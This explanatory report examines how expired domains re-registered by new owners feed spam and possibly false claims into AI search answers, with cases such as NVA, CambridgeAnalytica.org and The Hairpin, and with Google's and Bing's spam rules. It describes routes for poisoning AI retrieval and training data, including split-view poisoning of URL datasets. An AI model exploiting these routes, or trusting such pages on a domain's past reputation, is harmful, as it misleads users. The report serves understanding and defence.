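# Expired domains as a route for false claims into AI search answers

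## What a new owner inherits when a domain expires

NVA, an arts charity in Glasgow, closed in 2018, and its domain name later passed to a new owner who filled the site with casino recommendations. When the search marketing agency Digitaloft asked ChatGPT for an online casino, the chatbot cited that site as a source.

A domain name is the part of a web address that a person or organisation registers, such as example.org. Registering one is closer to leasing it than owning it. According to ICANN's *Part V*, a renewal guide from the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, a registration typically runs for one to ten years, and a holder who does not renew may lose the name. Someone else can then register the name, making it a re-registered domain, and publish on it. Other websites, search engines and databases do not automatically treat the domain as new, so an AI system that searches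 the web can mistake the new owner's page for evidence from the old one.

### How the lease runs out

Each domain involves three parties. A registry manages all the names under an ending, as Verisign does for .com. A registrar, such as GoDaddy, sells names to customers. The registrant is the customer who holds the name. ICANN sets common rules for most "generic" endings, such as .com, .org and .net, while national bodies set their own rules for country endings such as .uk and .de.

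The holder of a generic domain loses it in stages. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to warn the holder about a month before expiry, about a week before, and again within five days after. These warnings do not always arrive. *Domain-Z*, a 2016 security study by Lever, Walls and colleagues, describes holders whose only contact details are on the expiring domain itself.

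After a domain expires, its holder can usually still renew it for 30 to 45 days, according to *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026). A registrar may delete the name sooner, even on the day it expires. If the registrar waits, ICANN requires it to cut off the old website for at least the last eight days in which renewal is possible, which may alert a holder who missed the renewal emails.

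When the registrar deletes an expired name, a 30-day redemption period begins. The registry switches off the records that connect the name to a server, and only the old holder can get the name back, usually for a higher fee. The name then spends five days pending deletion, when nobody can recover it. After that, the registry purges the name and anyone may register it. If every stage runs its usual length, this happens 65 to 80 days after expiry. If the registrar deletes the name as soon as it expires, it happens after about 35 days.

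Sought-after names do not stay free for long. Dropcatching means registering an expired name as soon as the registry releases it, and specialised services do this for customers who order in advance. *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) reports that Verisign at the time began releasing expired .com names at 2 p.m. Eastern time each day and worked through them one by one for up to an hour, while the services flooded its systems with requests.

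Country domains can follow a different timetable from generic ones. The .uk ending is about to move to the generic timetable. This is clear from comparing the current rules on The UK Domain, an information site of the registry Nominet, with Nominet's *UK Registry-Registrar Lifecycle Policy* (2026).

| Stage | Most generic domains | .uk until 8 February 2027 | .uk from 9 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
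| Renewal period | 30 to 45 days | 30 days | up to 45 days |
| Redemption | 30 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Pending deletion | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| Release, counted from expiry | day 65 to 80 | day 95 | day 80 at the latest |

In Germany, DENIC's *Redemption Grace Period for .de* prevents third parties from registering a deleted name for 30 days. Some other country registries allow a shorter recovery window or none, according to the security company Infoblox.

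### Auctions before deletion

Many expired names are never released, because the registrar sells them first. The registrar controls the name throughout the renewal period and, as Lauinger and colleagues point out, pays nothing to hold it during those weeks. It can therefore auction the name and delete it if nobody bids. The old holder takes no part in the sale and receives none of the money.

At GoDaddy, the holder of an expired domain can no longer renew it manually from day 30 after expiry if someone has bid on it. All auctions end on day 43, when the winner becomes the registrant and unsold names go back to the registry. Ascio, a registrar that works through resellers, describes a stricter arrangement in *Domain Auctions and Expirations*. Since 21 September 2026, it has sent eligible unrenewed names to auction instead of deleting them. Those names have no redemption period, and their holders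 can renew them only until 30 days after expiry.

Whether an expired domain was auctioned or released affects how easily anyone can tell that it changed hands. Anyone can look up a domain's registration record, which typically includes its creation and expiry dates, through WHOIS or its successor, RDAP. Registries for generic endings must provide the creation date, but many country registries do not publish it, according to Infoblox. A domain registered again after deletion gets a new creation date, and its current record shows no trace of the earlier registration. An auctioned domain keeps its original date, so its record can show fifteen years of unbroken registration even if the present owner acquired it last week. It also skips the five weeks of redemption and pending deletion, when a long outage might have alerted somebody. Infoblox identifies re-registered domains by their new creation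 dates, so its daily counts generally leave out domains that changed owner before deletion.

The holder's name seldom shows whether a domain has changed hands, because privacy rules and privacy services now hide it in most registration records. Muzammil and colleagues note that no standard exists for telling users about such a change.

### What stays in place

Lever and colleagues introduced the term residual trust for the reputation that a domain carries over from its past use to whoever holds it next. In practice it is the credit that people, links and software go on giving a name because of its earlier owner. Most of it sits on other people's computers, where the old owner cannot withdraw it:

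- Inbound links. Every site that linked to the old owner still links to the same address. The BBC, CNN and Bloomberg all have links to NVA's former domain.
- Search history. Search engines hold saved results and years of data about the site. The United Nations University, in UNU's *The Danger of Expired Domains*, counts this history among the things that work in a bad actor's favour, along with old links and the memory of partners and staff.
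- Encyclopedia references. A footnote that supported a sentence in Wikipedia can lead to an unrelated business, which makes it a usurped reference.
- Reputation scores. Security products and ranking software may rate a ten-year-old name above one from last week, even if the ten years belong to somebody else.
- Dataset entries. Collections of web addresses for training or testing AI systems keep the address after its owner has gone.

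Email for the old organisation also starts to arrive at the new owner's server if the new owner sets one up to receive it.

A new owner gets the domain name but not the old pages, which were files on a server. Web archives make those pages easy to restore. UNU describes an organisation that gave up a project's domain when the project ended. A third party apparently acquired it, restored the archived pages with the organisation's logo and contact details, and republished the site. Some of the pages now carry material unrelated to the project, but most of the site would still have resembled the original to a visitor who checked.

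Residual trust can also be negative. A domain that once served malware may stay on blocklists even after an honest buyer takes it over. Neither kind of trust is sure to last, because a search engine or security firm that detects the change of owner can discount the domain's history.

### From a question to a cited page

An answer engine is an AI system that searches the web and writes an answer, usually with citations. Products differ in detail, but a typical one works like this:

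1. The user asks a question, and the language model turns it into one or more search queries.
2. The system sends the queries to a search index, a catalogue of pages that a crawler (a program that visits websites and copies their text) has built up beforehand.
3. Ranking software orders the matching pages. It may weigh how well the text fits the query, how recent the page is and how many other sites link to it.
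4. The system fetches some of the top pages, either live or from a saved copy, and passes their text to the model.
5. The model writes an answer from that text and attaches the addresses as citations.

Retrieval is the finding and reading that happen before the model writes. It doesn't require a check on who controls the domain, so a builder who wants one has to add it. Links and age can affect the ranking and may date from the old owner, while the text that reaches the model comes from the new one. The reader then sees a familiar domain name under the answer and may give it credit a second time.

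### Three routes to the new owner's page

An AI system can reach a page on a re-registered domain through search, an old link or a stored list of addresses. In each case, someone trusted the domain under its previous owner, and the system reads the page after the domain has changed hands.

On the search route, the page ranks for the user's query, helped by trust from links that other websites made to the old owner, often years ago. The AI system reads the page when the user asks, or reads the copy from the crawler's last visit. NVA's former domain probably reached ChatGPT this way, although Digitaloft could see only the citation and not the ranking behind it. A search engine has a fair chance to intervene because it has a record of both the old topic and the new one. Its crawler must already have seen the casino text for the page to match a question about casinos.

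In the link route, an AI system reads a trustworthy page, such as an encyclopedia article or a government report, and opens one of its links. The writer or editor who added the link trusted the page behind it at the time, presumably after looking at it, but the system reads whatever is there when it follows the link. Search ranking plays no part, so a search engine that has demoted the domain gives no protection unless the fetching software consults that search engine.

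The same problem has affected ordinary web browsing. Infoblox describes a marketing start-up whose content-delivery domain expired after a larger company bought the business. Major media sites had embedded addresses on that domain in their pages, and for years those addresses returned nothing. In February 2026 someone registered the domain and began sending the sites' visitors to malware, though the sites themselves had changed nothing.

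The list route relies on a file of web addresses compiled earlier. Makers of large web datasets often publish only the addresses and leave each user to download the contents. A company may also compile a list of approved sources for its own assistant. The compilers looked at the pages and accepted them, but the contents are read when they are downloaded, perhaps years later, and by then an address may return something else. Deliberately exploiting this delay is called split-view poisoning.

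Lever and colleagues describe a close parallel in software updates. Many users of the Debian operating system had put debian-multimedia.org, an unofficial source of media programs, on the list of addresses from which their computers fetched updates. The operator moved to another domain, the old one expired, and a stranger registered it. Debian's maintainers had to ask users to delete the entry by hand. Debian's digital signatures could expose a tampered package, but Lever and colleagues doubted that every user had the right key installed or would heed the warning.

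How long the damage lasts also depends on the route. A false page found through search or a link can drop out of later answers once the page disappears or the system blocks it, but a downloaded copy stays in the dataset, and in any model trained on it, even after the domain is clean.

### Hacking, subdomains and ordinary sales

Hacked sites can carry pages that look much like those on a re-registered domain, but the rightful owner still holds the domain and can remove them. A search for lapsed registrations would not find these sites. Digitaloft found casino pages on the websites of a practising attorney in California and an American summer camp, and inferred that both sites had been hacked. The text on the summer camp's page was white on a white background.

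A subdomain is a name that the holder of a domain creates beneath it, such as es.vaccines.gov under vaccines.gov, and someone else can sometimes take it over without the domain expiring. Organisations often point a subdomain at an outside hosting service, then close the account and forget to remove the record that points there. Somebody else may then be able to claim the abandoned address at the hosting service and publish under the organisation's name. The news site 404 Media found spam articles on es.vaccines.gov. However the spammers got in, they did not do it by registering an expired domain, because only US government bodies can register .gov domains.

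An expired domain can also give its buyer influence over another domain that never lapsed. In 2012 Benedictine University in Illinois relied on an outside company for some of the servers that direct traffic to its address, ben.edu. That company's domain expired, and according to Lever and colleagues, a search marketing firm bought it and answered requests for ben.edu with the address of an advertising site. The university's other servers kept working, so the fault was intermittent.

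Ordinary sales are the hardest transfers for an outsider to distinguish from purchases of expired domains. The owner of a magazine may sell its name, archive and domain together while the registration is active, and the old links then still lead to the articles they were meant for. Lauinger and colleagues regard such sales as less of a concern because the owner has agreed to them. But the owner's consent does not oblige the buyer to keep the archive or the editorial standards. The registration record also looks much the same as it does after a registrar's auction, because the creation date does not change in either case. An investigator therefore has to look at what happened to the publication itself to tell the two apart.

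## Estimating how many expired domains are taken over, by whom and at what price

In the first half of 2026, new owners registered about 50,400 expired domains a day under generic endings such as .com, according to Infoblox. Including the country endings for which the company has data, the figure was about 65,000. With or without country endings, around a fifth of newly registered domains had a previous owner. The share was 24.5% for .com and close to 30% for .net and .xyz.

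The counts come from a three-part study that Infoblox published in August 2026. The company sells DNS security, which protects networks by screening the domain names their computers look up, so it has a commercial interest in showing that old domains are dangerous. That interest is little reason to doubt the counts, but more reason to doubt the conclusion of the third part, *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026), that re-registered domains are arguably riskier than brand-new ones. Infoblox had admitted in the first part that it could not work out what the new owners do with most re-registered domains.

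### What the daily count leaves out

Infoblox compares new registrations with its record of every domain it has seen over the years and calls each match "dropcatch". The label is broader than the usual meaning of dropcatching because it can include names that had been unregistered for years. An owner who lost a name by accident and registered it again a month later would also count.

However, the count misses domains that registrars auction before deletion. Older research on closed banks gives some idea of how many names can change hands that way. In *The Ghosts of Banking Past*, Moore and Clayton (2014) checked who held 2,302 web addresses of American banks that had closed or merged between 2003 and 2013. Banks no longer controlled 53% of them. Only 535 names had lapsed after the bank closed, and 326 of those had been registered again. Yet *Former bank websites put to 'sinister' use*, a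 summary from Moore's university, SMU, reports that 1,030 names had new holders. The other 700 or so therefore seem to have changed hands without being deleted. Bank names are unusually attractive, so the proportion may well be lower for ordinary names.

Moore and Clayton also found that banks that had collapsed or needed a rescue merger had 2.4 times the odds of losing their domain names compared with healthy banks, after adjusting for size and time since closure. The odds rose by about a third with each additional year since closure. Once a domain had lapsed, someone new was more likely to register it if the bank had been large.

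As a measure of the risk to AI answers, the daily count is also too high in one respect, because most expired names never had much of a website. Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues (2018), in *Panning for gold.com*, followed 28 million .com, .net and .org names that came up for deletion during nine months of 2017. Buyers took about a tenth of them, mostly on the day of release, and Lauinger and colleagues found a similar share. Buyers preferred names that had hosted a website. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, held pages from 10.8% of the names bought immediately, compared with 3.2% of those nobody bought.

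Nearly nine in ten caught names had no archived page. If the 10.8% applied to Infoblox's count for 2026, about 5,400 of the 50,400 names re-registered each day, or nearly two million a year, would once have had an archived site. This estimate is rough because the archive has grown since 2017, and Infoblox covers more domain endings and includes names that stayed unregistered for longer.

### Who registers them

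GoDaddy handles the most re-registered names, with a median of 5,246 a day, followed by Namecheap with 4,385 and the specialist service DropCatch.com with 3,568. These registrar figures don't identify the customers. Infoblox searched old registration records and server changes for clues about the buyers and their plans, but the same patterns appeared in very different situations. For example, a business may leave a name idle for weeks before using it, and an investor's temporary set-up can look like ordinary hosting.

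Miramirkhani and colleagues could learn more about who held the names, because many registration records in 2017 still included the holder's email address. They grouped about a million records by that address. On the day of release, dropcatching services held 60% of the names, many of which would later pass to customers. Professional investors, who each had 100 to 10,000 names, together held 27%, and smaller buyers held 12%. A single email address accounted for more than 11,000 names, which would have cost at least $115,000 at the lowest fee charged by the registrar this buyer used most.

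SIDN, the registry for the Dutch .nl domain, says in *Used domain names are valuable*, its commentary on the Infoblox study, that dropcatching is legitimate and usually has an honest motive. For example, a start-up may want the extra visitors, or a firm in the same line of business may want the name. SIDN gives no figures for this, and it earns fees from registrations. Infoblox itself registers some expired domains to keep them away from criminals.

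### Sable Squirrel's 10,000 domains

The second part of the study follows one buyer, a group Infoblox calls Sable Squirrel, which controls more than 10,000 domains. The group is probably based in Asia and is active in several countries. Most of its domains support pirated football broadcasts in Vietnamese, which steer viewers towards betting sites that Infoblox believes the group also owns. Since late 2025 the group has used 405 of its domains to control computers infected with malware, often while those domains were still showing football.

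The group buys expired domains at auction, mainly through GoDaddy and DropCatch.com. The domains' former owners include news outlets, charities, universities and civic campaigns. Four that belonged to a General Electric health initiative, a French football club, a pioneering community bank in Brazil and a long-running policy blog now carry pirated sport. Another belonged to Ve Interactive, a British advertising technology company that collapsed in 2017. Thousands of other websites still contact that domain every day, so the group receives their traffic without having to advertise.

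Infoblox found prices for about 160 of the purchases, which total more than $430,000, an average of about $2,700. From these it estimates that the group has spent more than $7 million on expired domains. At that average price, $7 million would buy about 2,600 domains, roughly a quarter of the 10,000 that the group controls. The rest could be new names, which the group also registers cheaply in large numbers, many of them variations on its streaming brands.

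The $7 million is much less certain than the $430,000. If the group bought about 2,600 expired names, Infoblox has priced only 160 of them, or one in sixteen. Expensive sales may also be easier to trace than cheap ones, since the trade press publishes lists of each day's highest prices. If the remaining names cost less than those 160, the group has either spent less than $7 million or bought more than 2,600 domains.

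The group quickly starts using the domains it buys. Among the expired names Infoblox could trace from purchase to first use, 24% were live on the same day and 94% within two weeks. A company that checks its list of approved sources once a month would usually find the new content already there. The group's buying also follows the football calendar. About 12% of the purchases Infoblox could date, going back to June 2023, were made in May 2026, just before the World Cup.

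Infoblox considers it highly likely that Sable Squirrel is the piracy network known as Xoi Lac TV. If so, police action has barely slowed the group. The Vietnamese authorities froze the network's main sites in February 2026, and in March they charged 30 suspects and seized assets worth about $12 million. Sable Squirrel's new domain registrations nearly stopped for one month, then returned to their earlier level in March and passed it in April.

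Sable Squirrel is large, but it is an unlikely source of false statements in answers to English-speaking users. Its streaming pages are in Vietnamese, and it now blocks visitors from outside Vietnam and a few countries with large Vietnamese-speaking populations. The servers that lead to its betting sites also send automated visitors to dead ends. The prices it pays matter more here, because a business that keeps paying thousands of dollars for old domains presumably benefits from their links and traffic.

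### What a name costs

Most domains sell for far less. NameBio (2025), which tracks domain sales of every kind, recorded 2,749 sales in its report for 8 August 2025. Of these, 2,332 were for less than $100 and averaged about $15. The other 417 averaged $1,118, but one sale, tech.ai for $110,000, made up nearly a quarter of their total value.

Domains with a recognisable past sell for more. On the same day, nasaimages.org sold for $11,100 at DropCatch.com. In May 2025, NameBio listed cornelwest2024.com, a name that matches the philosopher Cornel West's presidential campaign, at $24,500. Names from smaller projects and events are cheaper. DomainGang (2025), a news site about the domain trade, reported that ipccbilbao2023.org sold for $2,600 and UrticariaCronica.org, whose name is Spanish for chronic hives, sold for $1,500 in DropCatch.com's auctions of 24 September 2025. Private sellers also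 use those auctions, so some of the names in such sales reports may not have expired.

Even Sable Squirrel is a small part of this market. DSAD Newsletter's *How Much Does GoDaddy Make From These Expired Auctions* (2025) lists daily totals for GoDaddy's auctions of expiring names in September 2025. They add up to about $4.6 million, although the newsletter prints a total of $4.9 million. Sable Squirrel has spent an estimated $7 million over about three years, which is less than $200,000 a month across all auction houses.

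Auction prices also overstate what an attacker would have to pay. *Domains Do Change Their Spots*, by So and colleagues, argues that some expired names are valuable to an attacker but of little interest to investors. An attacker may be able to register a long, ugly name without bidding against anyone, even though thousands of computers still contact it for updates. The researchers bought 201 expired domains to investigate the risk. Another research team estimated that corrupting a small part of a large image dataset would cost $60.

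Former owners who want a domain back face a different price. Infoblox lost one of its own domains after missing the renewal emails, and the new holder wanted $40,000 to return it. Infoblox declined, and the asking price has since risen to more than $52,000. Other organisations told Infoblox that sellers had asked them for over $100,000.

### Buyers of domains with a criminal past

Some buyers look for domains that criminals have abandoned. Hackers who break into a website often leave code there that contacts a domain they control, and the code keeps sending requests after that domain expires. In the third part of its study, Infoblox describes three groups that register such domains and redirect the hacked sites' visitors to advertising networks, scams or malware. Together, the groups have acquired more than 4,000 domains. They send harmless files to most security scanners, which may explain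 why Infoblox found no earlier report on any of the groups.

Demand for expired domains predates AI search. Lever and colleagues identified 27,758 domains from public blacklists that had expired and were then re-registered for malicious use over a six-year period. Miramirkhani and colleagues found that in 2017, buyers re-registered formerly malicious domains at about twice the rate of others. About a fifth of those served malicious content again, compared with 1.2% of domains with no known malicious history. This trade has little direct bearing on AI answers, because the buyers want the visitors of hacked sites and don't need to publish anything that a search engine would rank.

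### CambridgeAnalytica.org as an AI-written publication

CambridgeAnalytica.org has had at least two uses since its first owner let it go. Cambridge Analytica was a political data firm that closed in 2018, after journalists revealed it had improperly harvested Facebook data from tens of millions of people. In 2023 a contributor to Tactical Tech, a group that investigates the use of technology in politics, noticed the firm's website was back online. The pages looked familiar but carried unrelated links and advertisements, including one in Japanese for imported medicines.

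Tactical Tech traced the change with free tools. The Wayback Machine had copies of the site from 2014 to mid-2019, then none until 2020. The registration record listed a creation date of 21 June 2020 and a DropCatch.com company as the registrar. An older record listed Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive. Tactical Tech concluded that a new and most likely unrelated owner had restored part of the old site to attract visitors to the advertisements.

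By July 2026, Cambridge Analytica's former domain hosted *CA Privacy Watch*, a site that publishes AI-generated articles about data, privacy, AI and pop psychology. In *Cambridge Analytica's Website Is Now an AI Slop Farm*, Harrison Dupré (2026) found extensive plagiarism in the articles and at least one author who does not exist. The domain may have changed owners again after the spam period.

This takeover is harder to detect than most because articles about privacy look natural on a domain that became famous through a privacy scandal, unlike casino tips on an arts charity's website. News reports about the scandal may have linked to the firm's site, and a system that only counts links would treat those links as endorsements. The case is good evidence that the new site used an invented author and the firm's name, but weaker evidence that it made false claims, because a plagiarised article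 can be accurate.

### What the new owners wanted

Most documented buyers wanted to make money from visitors. Miramirkhani and colleagues visited 375,537 caught domains a month after release. About 69% showed either a placeholder page or advertisements, often for online casinos, while 18% returned errors and roughly 10% had real content. The researchers counted 5,905 malicious domains, or 1.6% of the total, although a summary table in their paper gives 0.2%. The later EchoLoc study found a much higher malicious share, 13.9% of the re-registered domains that were looked up.

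Parked domains, which are unused names with a placeholder page, have since become more dangerous to visit. Krebs on Security's *Most Parked Domains Now Serving Malicious Content* (2025) reports that the vast majority now redirect people to scams and malware. Its screenshots, from Infoblox, show one domain returning a harmless page on one visit and deceptive content to a mobile user on another. A crawler that receives the harmless page finds almost nothing to quote.

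Most of the cases in this research involve gambling, pirated streaming or advertising, and very few involve deliberately planted factual claims. The two categories can overlap. The new owner of NVA's domain presumably wanted gambling revenue, but the site's recommendations were also claims about which casinos customers should use.

The surveys were also poorly suited to finding planted claims. Infoblox looks for malware and fraud, so it would have little reason to investigate a quiet website with wrong dates or invented medical advice. Miramirkhani and colleagues classified pages by appearance, structure and security warnings, so they would have classified such a website as real content. By their figures, about one expired name in a hundred got a new owner immediately and had real content a month later, but they did not check whether any of that content was true.

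## Judging whether search engines still credit the old owner's reputation

An old domain's links help its new owner only if search engines keep counting them after the domain changes hands. In 2003 Google announced that it would stop counting such links. Its current rule depends largely on what the buyer intends to do with the domain.

### How a link outlives the page it was meant for

*A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) divides search ranking into relevance and importance. Relevance is how closely a page's text matches the query. Importance comes from other pages' links to the page and does not depend on the query. When a domain is re-registered, only the importance carries over from the old owner.

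A link works like a vote that somebody casts for a page at one time and a search engine counts later. PageRank, Google's original method of counting links, splits each linking page's score equally among the pages it links to. In its simplest form:

score of a page = the sum, over every page that links to it, of (that page's score ÷ the number of links on it)

Suppose three pages on different sites link to an arts charity. The charity closes, its domain expires, and a casino reviewer registers it.

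| Linking page | Its score | Links on it | Points passed to the charity | Points passed to the casino site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| University reading list | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Volunteer's blog post | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | 3 |

The volunteer notices the casino and deletes the link. The newspaper doesn't revise old articles, and nobody maintains the reading list. The casino site therefore keeps 86% of the charity's points, although none of the three people who made the links chose to recommend it. The same site on a new domain would start with no points and would need six links like the volunteer's to match it.

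Search engines also treat the clickable words of a link as a description of the page it leads to, as Farooq explains. A link that reads "community arts projects" therefore does little to help a page about roulette rank.

A search engine that detects the change of owner can also correct the count. It can drop every link made before the handover, which leaves the casino site with no points until someone makes a new link to it. Or it can reduce the value of all links as they age. If a link lost half its value every five years, the two surviving links would pass on 0.75 points after ten years instead of 3.

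Google's engineers had worked out versions of both corrections by the end of 2003. In the patent application *Information retrieval based on historical data*, Acharya, Cutts and colleagues (2005) propose ranking a page by "a decaying function of the age of the linkage data". They also propose checking whether the page still matches the text of the links to it, and monitoring the domain's expiry date and name servers, the machines that direct traffic to it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Updated Google Patent Hints At Linkage Penalties and Site Expiry* (2008) quotes a passage about a domain that expires and goes to a different party. The application is evidence that Google had a workable method, but companies patent many ideas they never use.

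An expired domain's new owner may inherit credit from its old pages as well as from the links to it. Google says in its current spam policies that it generally presumes a new page is about as good as the other pages on its domain. It doesn't say how soon it drops that presumption after the domain changes hands.

Outsiders cannot judge this credit from a commercial score either. Ahrefs, which sells tools for search engine optimisation (SEO), gives each site a Domain Rating from 0 to 100 based on the links to it. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) warns that such third-party "authority" scores do not correspond to any of Google's own signals. A high Domain Rating on a re-registered domain shows that the old links still exist, but Google may count them fully, partly or not at all.

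### Google's promises before 2024

The claim that Google discards an expired domain's old reputation goes back to a forum post of 7 March 2003, *Good news about expired domains* (GoogleGuy, 2003). GoogleGuy was a Google representative who answered questions on the forum WebmasterWorld. He announced that "the authority for a domain will be reset when a domain expires", even if old links to it remained on the web. Google would phase in the change over several months. One forum member hoped to pick up an expired meditation domain for a new meditation site and asked whether the old links would still count, since they would still be relevant. GoogleGuy replied that they would not and that the new owner would have to earn links "the old-fashioned way".

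GoogleGuy also promised that owners who let a domain lapse by accident and registered it again would be safe. Google had data going back to 2000 to help it tell the cases apart. Two days after the announcement, one forum member complained that re-registered sites were getting no credit for their new links, but in April another saw "lots of expired domains" still ranking on their old links. GoogleGuy never answered a question about whether the software discounted individual links or marked down the whole domain, and his answer might have explained the first complaint. The forum members all had sites of their own to promote, so their reports are weak evidence either way.

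The reset did not cover names that registrars pass to a new holder without deleting them, as in today's auctions. By July 2006 this practice was defeating Google's clean-up, according to Domain Name Wire's *Domain name reassignment foils Google* (2006). Three years later Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, spoke of "expired or effectively expired domains", which suggests Google was trying to close this gap. TheDomains' *Google Doesn't Count Existing Backlinks* (2009) relays this from an interview by the search journalist Danny Sullivan. Cutts accepted that links could reasonably carry over when one company buys another, but Google would not explain how it tells such a purchase from one made for the links.

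Buyers kept acquiring expired domains for their links. In 2010 the SEO writer Aaron Wall published an example involving a large brand, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Deja Vu* (2010) reported.

Google's later statements are more guarded than GoogleGuy's. John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for the company, advised them not to "assume there's old & tasty SEO-juice to lick up" on an old domain, as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's John Mueller* (2022). His remark advises against relying on old links but does not rule out that they still count.

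Another time, somebody asked Mueller directly whether Google resets the links of expired domains. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google on Dealing With Sneaky Use of Expired Domains*, he did not answer that part. He said that no single factor identifies an abuser, and that people often revive an old site or hand one over for normal reasons. He thought Google mostly handles these cases correctly, but "I don't think we always get it right". If Google reset the links of every expired domain, it would not need this caution, so GoogleGuy's announcement is a poor guide to what Google does now.

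### The rule of March 2024

On 5 March 2024 Google added "expired domain abuse" to its spam policies. Google defines this as buying an expired domain and repurposing it, primarily to manipulate search rankings, with content that offers users little or nothing of value. Google's example is a buyer who fills a medical site's former domain with low-quality casino material, hoping to rank well on the earlier owner's reputation. In its announcement, Google allows anyone to use an old domain for "a new, original site that's designed to serve people first".

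The definition was still in force in November 2026. Google's policy page illustrates it with affiliate content on a former government agency's site, commercial medical products on a former medical charity's site, and casino content on a former elementary school's site.

Google introduced the rule against practices that it had "seen grow in popularity". It would have had little need for the rule if old links had carried no weight since 2003. The popularity of these practices doesn't prove that they worked, since people also buy SEO services that do nothing, but it makes a complete reset hard to believe.

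The definition contains five tests, and software can settle only some of them.

| Test | What software can observe | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | A deletion, a new creation date or a long outage | Whether a name auctioned before deletion counts |
| Purchased | A published auction result, or a change of servers | Whether the holder is really new, since most records hide the name |
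| Repurposed | How far the new text differs from saved copies of the old | Whether the site has changed its purpose or merely developed |
| Primarily to manipulate rankings | Indirect signs, such as visitors who arrive almost only through search | What the buyer intended |
| Little or no value | Copied text, or many near-identical pages | Whether the page helps a reader |

The difficult cases depend on purpose and value. An openly disclosed relaunch of an old magazine by a new owner could meet the first three tests and still be allowed. Conversely, software that looks for a change of subject could miss both the restored United Nations University project site and the privacy articles on Cambridge Analytica's old domain.

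None of the five tests mentions accuracy. Suppose a buyer puts a readable, well-organised health guide on a former clinic's domain and includes one false statement about a drug. This rule would apply only if a reviewer decided that the guide has almost no value or that the buyer mainly wanted to manipulate rankings. Google's separate rule on scams covers "intentionally displaying false information about a business or service", which might fit a dishonest casino review but is a less natural fit for a false date or an invented medical finding.

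Google can sometimes act without proving that a domain changed hands. Its rule on "scaled content abuse" covers sites that publish many unoriginal pages mainly to manipulate rankings, and Google lists using generative AI for this purpose as an example. A plagiarised content farm could fall under that rule on any domain. The "site reputation" policy, which covers outsiders who publish on an established host's site, is less useful here because the new owner is the host after a takeover.

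### Enforcement since the rule

Google began enforcing the rule in the week it was announced. A spam update, a notable improvement to the software that detects spam, started on 5 March 2024 and finished on 20 March. It took 14 days and 21 hours, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2024 Spam Update Finished Rolling Out* (2024). Google's detection software also runs between updates, so it can catch a new owner's spam before the next one.

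Google also penalises sites through manual actions, in which a human reviewer decides that a site breaks the rules and Google ranks it lower or removes it from results. Google issued a wave of these penalties around 6 and 7 March. The site's owner receives a notice through Search Console, Google's tool for people who run websites, and can ask Google to reconsider. If Google's software demoted the site instead, the owner can fix it and wait, but recovery may take many months.

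The notice goes to the domain's current holder. The former owner doesn't receive one, and neither do the newspapers and universities whose links gave the domain its standing. Any of them could have reported the site to Google since late May 2024, when it added an option for expired domains to its public spam form, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024).

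The best-documented removal is that of The Hairpin, a website run by women that stopped publishing in 2018. Its domain expired in 2023, and a Serbian DJ named Nebojsa Vujinovic bought it and filled it with AI-generated articles. Search Engine Journal reports that he kept some of the original articles but replaced the writers' names with those of men who had no online presence. He admitted to Wired that he had bought the domain for its authority and reputation. By March 2024, a Google search for pages on the domain returned nothing.

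The case shows that Google can remove such a site completely. It is much weaker evidence of how often Google finds such sites unaided, because the buyer had told a well-known magazine what he was doing, and few buyers reveal their intent like that.

Google has continued to release spam updates. The dates below come from Google's status dashboard and Rijo (2026), *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*.

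| Spam update | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 26 August to 22 September | 26 days, 15 hours |
| March 2026 | 24 to 25 March | 19.5 hours |
| June 2026 | 24 to 26 June | 2 days, 1 hour |
| August 2026 | 18 to 21 August | about 3 days |
| September 2026 | 24 September to 8 October | 13 days, 16 hours |

The length of the September update does not show how much effect it had. Google called the update normal and did not explain its length. Rijo notes that Google also did not disclose which sites the update hit or how many searches it changed. Search Engine Roundtable (2024) asked Google what share of searches the March 2024 spam update affected and got no figure. Outsiders could not work out that share from movements in the rankings, because a separate, larger change to Google's ranking software began on the same day and was still under way when the spam update ended.

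No public measurement shows how well the rule works, and Google has not published how many re-registered domains it catches, misses or penalises by mistake. Infoblox's daily count of re-registrations gives some idea of how many domains Google might need to judge, but not of how often it judges them correctly. Mueller's remark that Google mostly gets it right is an employee's impression from the cases he had looked into, and it predates much of today's AI-written spam.

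### AI answers on Google and Bing

Google's spam policies now explicitly cover the AI answers in its search engine. These include AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with ordinary results, and AI Mode, which answers queries in writing. Until May 2026, Google defined spam as an attempt to deceive users or manipulate its systems "into ranking content highly". The new definition adds attempts to manipulate generative AI responses. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* shows the two versions side by side.

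The change to Google's spam policies applied existing rules and added no new ones, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The expired-domain rule still refers only to search rankings, but read with the policies' new introduction, it should also cover someone who buys a defunct charity's domain to get cited in an AI Overview. Google has not reported how often it has enforced the rule this way. The policies cover only Google Search, so they do not apply to other companies' chatbots.

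Microsoft's position is less specific. In February 2026 it rewrote its guidelines for sites that want to appear in Bing. They now also cover Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and "grounding" results, which are search results given to a language model as the basis for an answer. Bing may demote or remove sites it considers spammy, according to the introduction quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*.

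Search Engine Journal reports that Bing's new guidelines have a section on text written to trigger AI citations and another on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for a language model in a page. Bing may also leave out content produced in bulk without editorial review. Neither news site reports a rule on expired domains. A casino site on an old charity domain could still break one of the general rules, but Microsoft does not appear to have told site owners that buying a domain for its past reputation is itself an abuse. It also has not published any measure of how much a domain's old reputation still counts in Bing.

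### Answer engines that use somebody else's index

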